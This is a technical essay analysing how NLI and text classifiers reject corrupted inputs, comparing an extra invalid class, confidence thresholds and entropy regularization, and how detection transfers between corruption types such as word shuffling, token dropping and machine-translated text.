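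$$P(\text{invalid}|x) = \frac{a\,q(x)}{a\,q(x) + (1-a)\,p(x)}$$

$$P(y|x) = p(y|x)\,\bigl(1 - P(\text{invalid}|x)\bigr)$$

Bitterwolf and colleagues derive the same result for image classifiers with what they call a background class. They show that several methods trained on examples of unwanted inputs estimate the same two quantities but combine them differently. The first is the probability that the input belongs to the clean data, and the second is the probability of each label given that it does. Neither formula includes the input's meaning. An input counts as invalid to the extent that the corruption procedures are more likely than the source of the clean data to produce it.

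Suppose the best task label has probability $m$ when "invalid" is not an option. The classifier picks "invalid" when $a\,q(x)$ is greater than $(1-a)\,p(x)\,m$, that is, when

$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} > m\,\frac{1-a}{a}$$

With 4.5 invalid examples for each clean one, the fraction on the right is 1/4.5, or 0.222, so an input with $m = 0.9$ is classified as invalid once $q/p$ exceeds 0.2. With equal numbers of each, the ratio used in a later method, Forced Invalidation, the threshold is 0.9. The table also includes the case in which only 1% of inputs are corrupted.

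| Invalid examples per clean one | Limit on $q/p$ if $m = 0.9$ | Limit on $q/p$ if $m = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 1/99 | 89.1 | 49.5 |

For example, suppose a clumsy but genuine hypothesis is three times as likely to occur in the clean data as in the corrupted data, so $q/p = 1/3$, and its best label has $m = 0.9$. A classifier trained on 4.5 corrupted inputs for every clean one gives "invalid" a probability of 0.60 and the best label 0.36, so it rejects the pair. At one to one, the probabilities are 0.25 and 0.675, so the classifier returns the label. Each answer is optimal for its training mixture, but the 4.5 to 1 mixture is only appropriate if about four out of five inputs are nonsense.

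This overstates the effect of the mixture for an input that only one of the nine procedures could have produced. If the nine contribute equally, each supplies half an invalid example per clean one. For a sentence that could come from Shuffle but from none of the others, the ideal classifier would then choose invalid only if Shuffle were more than 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely as the clean source to produce it. A sentence that several procedures could produce is easier to reject.

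A developer who knows roughly how common corrupted inputs are can correct for the training mixture by subtracting a constant from the invalid logit. For a model trained on 4.5 corrupted inputs per ordinary one, the constant is $\ln 4.5 \approx 1.5$ for an even mixture and about 6.1 for a mixture with 1% corrupted inputs. This correction requires no retraining, but it is exact only for the ideal classifier and will let more corrupted inputs through.

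In the formulas for the ideal classifier, adding the invalid class multiplies all three NLI probabilities by the same factor. Their order never changes, so any loss of accuracy would come from false rejections rather than from confusing the three NLI labels. If ignoring the fourth output failed to restore the lost accuracy on MNLI, the loss would have to come from practical aspects of training, such as the extra epochs or the network's limited capacity.

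Pairs with contested labels are the most at risk of being wrongly rejected. The limit on $q/p$ falls as $m$ falls, so the classifier will reject an input with two nearly equal labels on weaker evidence than it would need to reject an obvious entailment. If only three of the five people who judged an SNLI pair chose its label, $m$ would be roughly 0.6, and the limit at 4.5 to 1 would drop to 0.13.

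Even so, an ideal classifier with an extra class can distinguish doubt about the label from doubt about the input. Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary classifier that predicts which country issued a one-euro coin. The national side identifies the country, but the common side is the same everywhere, so the classifier should spread its probability evenly over the countries when it sees that side. If the training data also contain poker chips in an extra class, the classifier will still do this for the common side, but will give almost all its probability to the extra class when it sees a chip. A classifier trained to give an even spread on chips would produce the same output for a chip and the common side of a coin. An NLI counterpart of the common side is a readable hypothesis on which people are split between neutral and contradiction.

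### Where the clean and corrupted data overlap

The training mixture matters only where $p$ and $q$ overlap. If no clean input could come from a corruption procedure, the ideal classifier would reject every corrupted input and no clean ones, whatever the ratio of clean to corrupted training examples. This may explain why adding the invalid class hurt performance on clean inputs much more in some datasets than in others. SNLI hypotheses are short, literal captions, so it is usually clear whether one is intact. MNLI hypotheses were written in response to ten very different kinds of text and are likely to be more varied. Even intact SST-2 text can look incomplete, as in "A by-the-numbers effort that won't do much to enhance the franchise", which has no main verb. The detection rates are consistent with this explanation, since SNLI had the highest detection rate and the smallest drop in performance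 of the four larger datasets, but five datasets are too few to confirm it.

MNLI's telephone transcripts are less likely to explain the errors on ordinary inputs than they seem. Transcribed speech appears only in the premises, because workers wrote all the hypotheses. The transformations alter only one text, normally the hypothesis, so messy premises are about as common in invalid pairs as in clean ones. An ideal classifier would therefore not treat a messy premise as evidence of corruption.

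Bitterwolf and colleagues tested an extra class on images, using outliers that overlap little with the ordinary images. They trained on CIFAR-100 or on CIFAR-10, a similar set with ten categories, and filled the extra class with photos from OpenImages. They varied the weight of these outliers in the loss from one tenth to twice that of the ordinary images. Accuracy stayed between 95.21% and 95.38% on CIFAR-10 and between 76.87% and 77.61% on CIFAR-100, and these differences are about as small as those between seeds. The results are encouraging, but they don't show that a ratio of 4.5 to 1 is harmless for text, where a corrupted sentence may differ from the original only in word order.

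Their accuracy figures also leave out rejections of ordinary inputs, which Gupta and colleagues' figures count as errors. To measure detection, they set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary images pass and 5% are rejected. The 95.21% accuracy on CIFAR-10 doesn't count these rejections as errors, since a classifier that rejected 5% of the images could label at most 95% correctly. Comparing it directly with the 85.44% on MNLI would therefore understate how much the extra class lowers accuracy on images.

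For an input that neither the clean source nor the corruption procedures could produce, $p$ and $q$ are both zero and the formula gives 0/0. A pair with a scrambled premise and an intact hypothesis is close to this case, because the NLI training data contain only scrambled hypotheses. A network will still give an answer for such a pair, but the training objective doesn't determine which. Bitterwolf and colleagues accordingly describe the extra class's probability as the optimal score only if the unwanted inputs in use come from the same source as those in training.

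Bitterwolf and colleagues set the rejection threshold to accept 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. When they used the probability of the extra class as the score, the model accepted only 0.05% of new OpenImages photos but 72.00% of CIFAR-100 images. The CIFAR-100 images were unwanted inputs of a kind missing from training. An ordinary classifier without an extra class, scored by its confidence, accepted 60.43% of them. The model with the extra class did best, accepting 55.16%, when the score was the highest probability among its task labels. This score falls both when the extra class gains probability and when the task labels have similar probabilities, so it uses both quantities the model has learned. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend it as the safest option when the kind of future inputs is unknown.

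## Thresholds and entropy penalties as alternatives

A three-label model can reject corrupted pairs without a fourth output if its confidence is reliably lower on them than on ordinary pairs. Gupta and colleagues tried calibrating the model better, setting a threshold on its confidence, and training it to be unsure about corrupted pairs. On MNLI, uncertainty training combined with a threshold caught 89% of corrupted pairs, while the invalid class caught 97% with slightly lower accuracy on clean pairs.

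### Better calibration

A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Expected calibration error measures departures from this. It sorts $n$ predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

On MNLI the error was 0.11. This agrees with the gap of about 11 points between RoBERTa's average confidence (98.27%) and average accuracy (87.31%) on ordinary pairs.

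Gupta and colleagues tried three standard corrections. Label smoothing trains on softer targets, for example 0.93 for the correct label and about 0.03 for each of the others, instead of 1 and 0. Focal loss multiplies the usual loss by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label, so pairs the model already gets right with high confidence add little to the loss. Temperature scaling leaves the trained model unchanged and divides its logits by a constant $T$, fitted on held-out data. These methods lowered the calibration error to between 0.05 and 0.09, but agreement on corrupted pairs hardly changed.

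Temperature scaling can't change agreement, which can be shown without an experiment. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged, so every predicted label stays the same and only the confidence changes. In the earlier example, RoBERTa gave entailment a probability of 0.99 for the intact pair and 0.97 for the sorted one. With $T = 2$, these become 0.88 and 0.80. The gap is wider, but a cut-off at 0.98 would have separated the two pairs without scaling.

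The other two methods change the training, so their failure is more informative. They probably fail because they learn only from ordinary pairs, and good calibration on ordinary pairs is very little evidence of good calibration on nonsense. A model with 87.31% accuracy on MNLI that gave every prediction a confidence of 87.31% would have a calibration error of zero there, but its confidence could not be used to tell a sentence from a scramble. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, object to temperature scaling on similar grounds, because it fits the overall distribution of confidence and does not correct overconfidence on particular inputs.

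### Setting a threshold

Thresholding rejects an input when its highest label probability falls below a value $\theta$. Gupta and colleagues applied temperature scaling, then searched for $\theta$ between $1/N$ and 1, where $N$ is the number of labels. They held out a tenth of the training set for tuning and picked the threshold that detected the most corrupted examples while keeping clean accuracy within three points of the original.

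On MNLI, the threshold detected 57.95% of the corrupted pairs and lowered clean accuracy to 83.40%. A threshold never replaces one task label with another, so the entire 3.91-point drop comes from rejecting pairs that the model had labelled correctly. The false rejection rate is higher than 3.91% if the threshold also rejected clean pairs that the model had labelled incorrectly. The drop exceeds the three-point limit, probably because the limit applied to the tuning data and not to the final test.

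Thresholding struggles because the average confidence on corrupted MNLI pairs is high, at 94.63%. If 57.95% of the pairs fall below $\theta$, they lower the average from 1 by at least $0.5795 \times (1-\theta)$, but the average is only 0.0537 below 1. Before temperature scaling, the threshold would therefore have to be at least 0.907 to reject that many pairs. A threshold this high also rejects ordinary pairs whose label is somewhat uncertain.

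Thresholding did worse on the other datasets, detecting 54.68% of the corrupted examples in SNLI, 36.82% in MRPC, 35.79% in SST-2 and 29.20% in QQP. On MRPC it did not reduce clean accuracy, so a higher threshold might have detected more within the limit on accuracy loss. A coarse search grid could explain why no higher threshold was chosen, because most confidences are close to 1 and a small increase in $\theta$ can reject many examples. Temperature scaling could not have helped on QQP, MRPC or SST-2. These tasks have two labels, so the top probability depends only on the size of the difference between the two logits, and scaling does not change how inputs rank by that difference.

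### Training for uncertainty

Entropic regularization tries to create the gap in confidence that thresholding needs. The entropy of a set of probabilities is

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

With three labels, the entropy of a prediction ranges from 0, when one label has all the probability, to $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, when all three are equally probable. Probabilities of 0.95, 0.025 and 0.025 have an entropy of 0.23.

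The idea comes from Feng and colleagues, who built their nonsense inputs by deleting the least important word of a text again and again for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. They reduced the SNLI hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street" to "dancing", and their model still predicted contradiction, with a confidence of 0.706 compared with 0.977 before. They then fine-tuned the model to maximise

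$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y|x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\bigl(f(y|\tilde{x})\bigr)$$

where $f(y|x)$ is the probability of the correct label on an ordinary example, $\tilde{x}$ is a reduced example, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the entropy term.

Gupta and colleagues use corrupted examples $D'$ in place of reduced ones and print the objective as a loss:

$$L = L_D + \lambda H_{D'}$$

Here $L_D$ is the cross-entropy on the ordinary data. The printed formula has the wrong sign on the entropy term. Training minimises a loss, so adding the entropy would make the model more certain about corrupted inputs, the opposite of the stated aim. Turning the objective of Feng and colleagues into a loss reverses both signs and gives $L_D - \lambda H_{D'}$.

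The error is almost certainly only in the formula. After three more epochs of training with $\lambda = 0.1$, average agreement on corrupted inputs fell to 35% and the model's uncertainty about them rose significantly. Minimising entropy would have lowered that uncertainty. Sinha and colleagues made a similar error when writing down their own version of the method. Their formula minimises log-likelihood plus entropy, which would also train the model to avoid the correct labels. Changing the minimum to a maximum corrects the formula.

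Dhamija and colleagues avoid the problem with a loss for image classifiers that has its minimum at equal probabilities. For an unwanted input and $C$ known classes, their Entropic Open-Set loss is

$$J_E(x) = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\log p_c$$

With three labels it equals 2.48 for the probabilities 0.95, 0.025 and 0.025, and 1.10 when all three are equal.

The choice of formula also affects how fast a confident model learns. For a corrupted pair with probabilities of 0.999, 0.0005 and 0.0005, the derivative of the entropy with respect to the top logit is $-p(\ln p + H)$, or about −0.008, while that of $J_E$ is $p - 1/3$, or about 0.67. The entropy term therefore has very little effect on the pairs where the model is most confidently wrong, and a $\lambda$ of 0.1 weakens it further. At a top probability of 0.95, the magnitudes are much closer, at 0.17 and 0.62. This could be one reason some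 corrupted pairs keep a high confidence after training, although none of these experiments compared the two losses on NLI.

Feng and colleagues' results on SNLI were modest. Accuracy on intact examples was 85.71% before fine-tuning and 85.72% after, and the average reduced hypothesis grew from 1.50 words to 2.20. For example, a hypothesis that had been reduced to "dancing" was now reduced to "two man dancing". Crowd workers labeled 32.37% of the reduced entailment examples correctly, up from 27.66%, compared with 76.40% of the intact ones. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened texts of the same length did not lengthen the reduced examples, so the effect depended on which words were removed.

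### Two remedies aimed at word order

Sinha and colleagues applied the entropy method to one scrambled version of each MNLI training pair. RoBERTa's accuracy on clean pairs rose from 90.5% to 90.8%. The share of pairs for which at least one of 100 scrambles received the correct label fell from 98.4% to 32.8%. After training, this share was also about a third on SNLI and the harder ANLI datasets.

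That figure is odd for a model that is supposed to be uncertain. Random answers would be right at least once in 100 tries for nearly every pair. A model would score one third if it gave the same label to every scrambled pair, because each label is correct for about a third of the data. The three probabilities may well be almost equal, with one label always slightly ahead. But a model that assigned high probability to neutral for every scrambled pair would get the same score, so the measure alone can't show that the model became uncertain.

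Zero is the wrong target, although Sinha and colleagues note that no model came close to it and see room for improvement. A three-label model could reach zero only by avoiding the correct label on every scramble of every pair, which requires knowing the correct label. Sinha and colleagues also set no threshold, so their unchanged clean accuracy includes no false rejections and isn't comparable with the results of Gupta and colleagues.

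*Out of Order* tests a remedy that does not use the model's uncertainty. Pham and colleagues first trained RoBERTa to tell real sentences from copies in which two random words had been swapped. They then replaced the output layer and fine-tuned the network on the target task. On RTE, the older entailment dataset, they tested each model on shuffled versions of examples it had originally labelled correctly. Accuracy on these shuffled examples was 80.76% after normal training and 64.01% when the word-swap training came first, compared with 50% for guessing. Clean accuracy on RTE rose from 72.20% to an average of 73.21% over five runs. On the other four classification tasks in this test, clean accuracy changed by between −0.28 and +0.14 points.

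This makes a model more sensitive to word order but doesn't enable it to reject anything. A developer who wants rejection could keep the first model, including the output layer that is normally discarded, as a filter in front of the NLI model. It distinguished real sentences from altered ones with about 95% accuracy on held-out data. If its errors were evenly split between the two, however, it would reject about 5% of ordinary sentences, which is more than the accuracy loss from the invalid class on MNLI. A filter trained on full shuffles would have an easier task, because swapping two words sometimes leaves a good sentence ("cats and dogs" for "dogs and cats").

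### The three methods side by side

Gupta and colleagues added a threshold to the entropy-trained model so that it, too, could reject inputs. The results on MNLI, where the baseline accuracy was 87.31%, were:

| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Change (points) | Corrupted pairs detected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold only | 83.40 | −3.91 | 57.95 |
| Entropic regularization with a threshold | 86.11 | −1.20 | 89.22 |
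| Invalid class | 85.44 | −1.87 | 97.10 |

Training on corrupted pairs clearly works better than using a threshold alone, but choosing between the two trained methods is harder. The entropy-trained model labelled about 66 more of the 9,815 ordinary pairs correctly, a difference small enough to be partly due to chance, but it missed 10.78% of the corrupted pairs, compared with 2.90% for the model with an invalid class.

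The trade-off is the same on QQP, where the entropy method had slightly higher clean accuracy but a lower detection rate. On SNLI, MRPC and SST-2, the invalid class did better on both measures. However, its lead in clean accuracy was only two examples on MRPC and one on SST-2. The lead was substantial only on SNLI, where the entropy method scored 89.65%, 1.23 points lower.

Each row of the table shows a method at only one of its possible settings. Raising the threshold of the entropy-trained model would catch more corrupted pairs but wrongly reject more ordinary ones, and adding a positive constant to the invalid logit would have the same effect on the model with an invalid class. A fair comparison would set the methods to the same clean accuracy, say 86%, and measure how many corrupted pairs each detects.

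The Open-Set Classification Rate curve of Dhamija and colleagues shows that comparison at every threshold. It plots the share of ordinary inputs that a model accepts and labels correctly against the share of unwanted inputs it accepts. Each of the three MNLI results is a single point on this graph, with 42.05% of corrupted pairs accepted under the plain threshold, 10.78% under the entropy method and 2.90% with the invalid class.

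Raising a threshold can never increase clean accuracy or the share of corrupted pairs accepted, so even a single point per method allows some comparison. To accept as few corrupted pairs as the entropy method, the plain threshold would have to be stricter, and its clean accuracy would be 83.40% at best. It therefore performs worse than both trained methods. For the entropy method to match the invalid class, its threshold would have to cut acceptances from 10.78% to 2.90% while rejecting no more than 0.67% of the ordinary pairs among those it now labels correctly. The full curve would show whether this is possible.

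There is a reason to expect the invalid class to come out ahead when labels are contested. Suppose an input has a 40% chance of being an ordinary pair, in which case its best label has a probability of 0.9. Under Dhamija and colleagues' loss, with ordinary and corrupted examples weighted as they occur in training, the ideal three-label classifier mixes the ordinary label probabilities with an even spread. The top probability is

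$$0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.56$$

An intact pair can also have a low top probability, such as 0.55, when people disagree about its label. Any threshold that rejects the probable nonsense at 0.56 also rejects this pair. An ideal classifier with an invalid class can reject the nonsense and still label the contested pair, because it gives "invalid" a probability of 0.60 for the nonsense and 0 for the contested pair. This difference may have contributed to the result on SNLI, where the crowd workers often disagreed.

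### Corruptions that were not in the training data

Gupta and colleagues used the same nine transformations for training and testing. Dhamija and colleagues argue that an extra class, which they call a background class, works less well on kinds of unwanted input that were not in the training data.

Dhamija and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with handwritten letters as the background class, and tested it on characters from Devanagari, an Indian script. The network put most of the new characters in the background class, but many overlapped with the digits, some with high probability. They attribute this overlap to the requirement that every unwanted input, whatever it resembles, must end up in one region of the network's feature space.

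Their alternative uses the length of the feature vector, the list of numbers that the output layer takes as input. If that vector is zero and the output layer has no constant terms, all the logits are zero and the network gives every label the same probability. Unfamiliar images already tended to produce shorter vectors in an ordinary network. The Entropic Open-Set loss strengthens this tendency, and a further loss, Objectosphere, explicitly shrinks the vectors of unwanted inputs and lengthens those of wanted ones. According to Dhamija and colleagues, networks trained with these losses handled several unseen image datasets significantly better.

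Much of this may not carry over to NLI. The digit network in the illustration represented each image with only two numbers, which leaves little room for a background class, whereas RoBERTa's output layer takes 768 numbers as input. The illustration also compares the background class with Objectosphere, so it doesn't isolate the effect of entropy. RoBERTa's confidence of about 95% on corrupted pairs suggests that the vectors for those pairs are far from zero before any special training.

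*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) offers broader support for training on unwanted examples. It adds a weighted penalty for outliers to the normal loss and tests on different outliers from those used in training. The paper reports that what the models learn generalises to unseen kinds of outlier. For classifiers, the penalty pushes the label probabilities towards equality, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) adds that the highest probability then separates ordinary inputs from outliers better. This supports using an entropy penalty rather than training without outliers, but it doesn't show that the penalty works better than an extra class.

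Part of the apparent difference between the invalid-class and entropy-trained models may come from how their outputs are scored. Gupta and colleagues could test this without retraining either model. They could score the invalid-class model by its highest task probability, which Bitterwolf and colleagues found worked best on unfamiliar images, and then compare the two models on corruptions that were in neither model's training data.

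## Training on one corruption and testing on the others

Gupta and colleagues tested the invalid class on unseen corruptions in an experiment described in their appendix. They trained nine models, each with a single type of corruption in its invalid class, and tested every model on all nine types. On average, the models detected 99.0% of the examples with the type of corruption they were trained on. On the other types, the average was 60.5%, and some models missed nearly all the corrupted examples.

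### Averages within and between families

The results fill a nine-by-nine table. The nine entries on its diagonal are for models tested on the corruption they trained on. The other 72 measure transfer, the detection of one type of corruption by a model trained on another. How well a model transfers depends heavily on which corruptions are involved:

| Training and test corruption | Entries | Average detection (%) |
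|---|---|---|
| The same | 9 | 99.0 |
| Different, both from the word-order family (Sort, Reverse, Shuffle, CopySort) | 12 | 92.8 |
| Different, both from the gradient-based family (Drop, Repeat, Replace, CopyOne) | 12 | 54.3 |
| From different families | 48 | 53.9 |
| All transfer results | 72 | 60.5 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that training a model to reject one corruption also helps it reject others in the same group. This is a fair description of the word-order group, but training on one gradient-based corruption helps with the other gradient-based corruptions no more than with corruptions from other groups.

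The gradient-based corruptions have little in common except how they choose tokens. Drop leaves a short string, Repeat fills half the sentence with one word, Replace puts random word fragments throughout it, and CopyOne leaves a single word. A model that has seen only repeated words in its invalid class therefore won't necessarily learn to reject sentences with missing words.

Even the 54.3% depends a good deal on one model. The model trained on Drop detected the other eight corruptions 87.4% of the time on average, so its eight miss rates add up to about 101 percentage points. If all of those misses were on Repeat, Replace and CopyOne, the other nine results in the gradient-based family would average about 50%. If some of the misses were on other corruptions, that average would be lower.

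Some of the individual results are far from these averages:

| Trained on | Tested on | Detected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sort, Reverse or Shuffle | Either of the other two | 98 or more |
| Sort | Replace | 41.45 |
| Sort | Drop | 29.33 |
| CopySort | Drop | 0.68 |
| CopySort | PBSMT | 0.05 |
| PBSMT | PBSMT | 98.64 |
| Drop | The other eight, on average | 87.4 |
| Each of the other eight, on average | Drop | 25.9 |

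Image recognition has a similar problem. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and Rauber (2018) found that networks trained on one kind of distorted image beat people at recognising objects under that distortion but did extremely poorly under others. The comparison is only partial, because those networks had to recognise objects despite the distortion, whereas a model with an invalid class has to reject corrupted inputs.

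### What transfers between Sort, Reverse and Shuffle

A model trained on Sort could reach a perfect score on its own corruption by checking whether the words are in alphabetical order. That check would be useless on Shuffle, because a shuffled sentence is rarely alphabetical. For example, the nine words of "The men are experts when it comes to electronics" have 362,880 possible orders, and only one is alphabetical. Since the model caught at least 98% of shuffled sentences, it must have learned something broader than alphabetical order.

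The same goes for Reverse, which puts the full stop at the front of the sentence. The model trained on Reverse also detected at least 98% of sorted sentences. A model that relied only on a leading full stop would miss the sorted version of the electronics sentence, where the full stop is still at the end.

RoBERTa can evidently tell a shuffled sentence from a normal one once it has a label for which word order matters. The earlier agreement scores, where it kept about 79% of its MNLI labels after shuffling, therefore don't show that it lacks this ability. Ordinary NLI training does little to make the model use its sensitivity to word order.

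A formatting difference would be a less interesting explanation. On the poster, Gupta and colleagues print one sorted hypothesis with a space before the full stop, which the original doesn't have. RoBERTa's vocabulary has a separate token for a full stop with a space before it, so a model could detect a corrupted sentence from the space alone. But their PBSMT example has the same space, and the model trained on CopySort detected only 0.05% of PBSMT outputs. If the poster reproduces the spacing of the actual data, at least that model wasn't relying on the space.

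Unlike the rest of its family, CopySort takes its words from the premise. An ordinary hypothesis seldom repeats every word of its premise, so complete overlap is nearly as good a clue to corruption as the scrambled order. MNLI premises are also fairly long, so the length of the hypothesis is another possible clue. A hypothesis corrupted by Drop is short and usually shares only some of its words with the premise. Both clues would therefore favour accepting it, which may be why the model trained on CopySort detected only 0.68% of Drop examples.

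Overlap can't be the whole explanation, though. The six results among Sort, Reverse and Shuffle are all between 98% and 100%, and the family average is 92.8%, so the six that involve CopySort must average between about 86% and 88%. Even if the models trained on Sort, Reverse and Shuffle caught every CopySort example, the model trained on CopySort must have caught at least 71% of the other three types on average. Hypotheses of those three types keep their own words, which seldom match the premise completely. The model had therefore learned something about word order, but this hardly helped when words were missing.

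### Why training on Drop works so well

Drop was the best corruption to train on and the hardest to detect for models that had not trained on it. Models trained on one of the other eight corruptions had an average detection rate of 57.1% on unseen types, 30 points lower than the model trained on Drop. When Drop itself was unseen, its average detection rate was 25.9%, compared with 64.8% for the other eight corruptions.

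One likely reason is that Drop does less visible damage. The surviving tokens keep their original order, so Drop's version of the electronics sentence, "the are comes to", still contains the grammatical phrase "comes to". To reject such a string, a model has to notice a few words that don't fit together, while the other corruptions usually contain many more such words.

A rough calculation shows how this could produce the asymmetry. Suppose a model classifies a hypothesis by the share of adjacent token pairs that were not adjacent in the original. It would have to estimate this share from how unusual the pairs are. Shuffle makes the share 100%. Deleting a random half of the tokens makes it 50% on average, because each surviving token has about an even chance of keeping its old neighbour. Overwriting a random half of ten tokens makes it 78% on average, because both tokens in a pair survive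 only 22% of the time.

A model trained on Shuffle could then have a cut-off anywhere between 0% and 100%. A cut-off at the midpoint, 50%, would miss about half of the Drop examples. For a model trained on Drop, the midpoint would be 25%, and nearly every shuffled or overwritten sentence would exceed it.

This sketch correctly predicts that a model trained on Sort, which also separates most neighbours, should detect Replace more easily than Drop. But with a cut-off of 50%, it also predicts that the model should catch most Replace examples, and the model caught only 41.45%. The sketch ignores the gradient scores too, which make the deletions non-random. Nor does it explain why the CopySort model failed almost completely on Drop, since CopySort disturbs word order as thoroughly as Sort does, so the kind of damage probably matters as well as the amount.

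Studies of image classifiers have also found better transfer from mild corruption to severe than the reverse. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (2020) describes classifiers trained to be uncertain about corrupted images, with a mild and a severe version of each type of corruption. It reports AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen corrupted image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On CIFAR-10, models trained on mild corruption detected the severe version with an average AUROC of 0.98, while models trained on severe corruption scored 0.89 on the mild version. Part of that gap would exist regardless of training because severe corruption is easier to detect.

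*Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) avoids this difficulty by keeping the test images the same and changing only the outliers used in training. Detection was best after training on images generated to lie close to the ordinary ones, followed by photos from CIFAR-100 and then house-number photos from SVHN. All three were better than no outliers. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023) report a similar result for text in *Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers*, where the most effective outliers for training a rejection network had representations resembling ordinary data.

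Training on PBSMT transferred less well than training on Drop, even though PBSMT output seems closer to normal English. Crowd workers judged 79.92% of PBSMT outputs invalid, compared with 85.79% for Drop. Resemblance to ordinary text therefore does not fully explain how well training transfers. PBSMT may have transferred less well because a model can recognise its output by features unrelated to lost meaning.

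### Signs that the model recognises the generator

The model trained on PBSMT marked 98.64% of PBSMT outputs as invalid and accepted the other 1.36%. If the sentences that the workers judged are typical, 20.08% of the outputs made sense. In that case, the model rejected at least 93% of the outputs that made sense (18.72 of 20.08 percentage points), even if every output it accepted made sense.

The workers may have been too lenient with some sentences. They accepted about 5% of the sorted, reversed and shuffled ones, often probably because of a careless click rather than because the sentence made sense. If we subtract 5 points from the share of PBSMT outputs they judged readable, about 15% remain, and the model would still have rejected at least 91% of those. These percentages are approximate because the sample was 100 sentences, but sampling error is unlikely to reverse the result.

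The most natural explanation is that PBSMT leaves detectable patterns in its output. It builds every hypothesis from a limited stock of phrases, so some phrases and some ways of joining them will be much more common in its output than in hypotheses written by people, even when the result makes sense. Cross-entropy training rewards the model for using any such difference.

Research on detecting machine translation supports this reading. Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, trained two multilingual encoders, mDeBERTa and XLM-R, to tell machine translations from human ones. The machine translations in the training data came from four systems. The test also included translations by three commercial language models that the encoders had not seen. These are averages over five English and Spanish test sets, for encoders that read one sentence at a time:

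| Encoder | Machine translations detected, familiar systems (%) | Machine translations detected, unfamiliar systems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa | 76 | 66 |
| XLM-R | 79 | 68 |

The sentence-level encoders hardly responded to translation quality, so the gap is probably not just a matter of the commercial models making fewer mistakes. mDeBERTa flagged 73% of low-quality translations and 76% of high-quality ones, and XLM-R flagged 70% and 74%. By contrast, general-purpose language models that had seen only six labelled examples flagged about 45% of the low-quality translations and about 16% of the high-quality ones. Yemanberhan and colleagues attribute the encoders' performance to stylistic or structural signals independent of quality, and partly to recognition of the particular systems in the training data.

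The translations in that study were far more fluent than PBSMT output, and detection fell by only about ten points on unfamiliar systems. So generators can partly share traces, at least if they are modern and do the same job. A direct test for NLI would compare how often the model rejects PBSMT outputs that people found readable with how often it rejects equally clumsy human-written sentences. If the model were responding to lost meaning, it should accept most of both.

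Image researchers have run into the same problem. Bitterwolf and colleagues say that outliers must not differ from ordinary images in any easily detected detail, such as the method of resizing. If the resizing differs, a network can learn to recognise it and reach 100% training accuracy without learning anything that helps on other outliers.

### Inputs that neither source could produce

The formula for the ideal classifier makes weak transfer less surprising. The classifier rejects an input $x$ when $q(x)/p(x)$ is large enough, where $q$ and $p$ are the probabilities of $x$ in the corrupted and the clean training data. For a model trained only on Sort, $q$ covers only inputs with alphabetically ordered hypotheses.

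The Drop output "the are comes to" is not in alphabetical order, so Sort can't produce it and $q = 0$. If no writer of clean hypotheses could produce it either, the ratio is 0/0 and the training objective does not determine the answer, as with a scrambled premise.

If a clean hypothesis could take this form even once in a billion cases, $p$ is slightly above zero, the ratio is exactly zero, and the ideal classifier accepts the string with certainty. More training data of the same two kinds would not help. By this standard, the CopySort model's detection rate of 0.05% on PBSMT is close to ideal, while the Sort model's 29.33% on Drop is higher than the training objective required.

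The training objective also did not require the excellent transfer from Sort to Shuffle, since almost no shuffled sentence is in alphabetical order. This transfer must come from how RoBERTa generalises, presumably with help from what it learned about normal word order in pretraining. A different network, or the same network with another random seed, might generalise differently. Training on Shuffle is a safer basis for transfer within the family because most outputs of Sort and Reverse are also possible outputs of Shuffle, although each particular order is rare.

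Training a classifier to reject one kind of invalid input can make it worse at rejecting another. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with SVHN photos in the extra class. Scored by the probability of that class, with the same 95% threshold as before, the model accepted 0.00% of new SVHN photos but 100.00% of uniform random noise images, which look nothing like photographs. A plain classifier without the extra class, scored by its confidence, accepted 75.69% of the noise images.

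The same model did reject some unfamiliar images. It accepted only 0.51% of smooth noise, in which the random values change gradually across the image. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest that it learned features characteristic of SVHN and rejects other images only if they happen to have similar features. CopySort's row in the transfer table looks similar, with at least 71% on related corruptions and almost nothing on Drop and PBSMT.

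When they filled the extra class with the much more varied OpenImages photos, the model accepted no uniform noise. The method was the same, so the extra class itself didn't cause the failure with SVHN. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) also supports the extra class, arguing that training on known outliers often carries over to unknown ones. Its extra class contains real images or text from categories outside the task. Real text on many subjects is far more varied than the output of a single program that sorts words.

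*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) is more sceptical because features that separate ordinary data from one set of outliers often don't generalise. In its experiments, training on outliers improved detection on most tests with unfamiliar kinds of object but not on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, probably because the digits look so different from natural photos. Using more varied training outliers evidently helps, but some new inputs will still fall outside their range.

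### What is missing from the table

Gupta and colleagues don't say which dataset the transfer table covers. The table includes all nine corruptions, which aren't all possible on SST-2 or MRPC, so the dataset must be MNLI, SNLI or QQP. The choice matters because a corruption such as Drop may be easier to spot in SNLI's short photo captions than in MNLI's more varied sentences.

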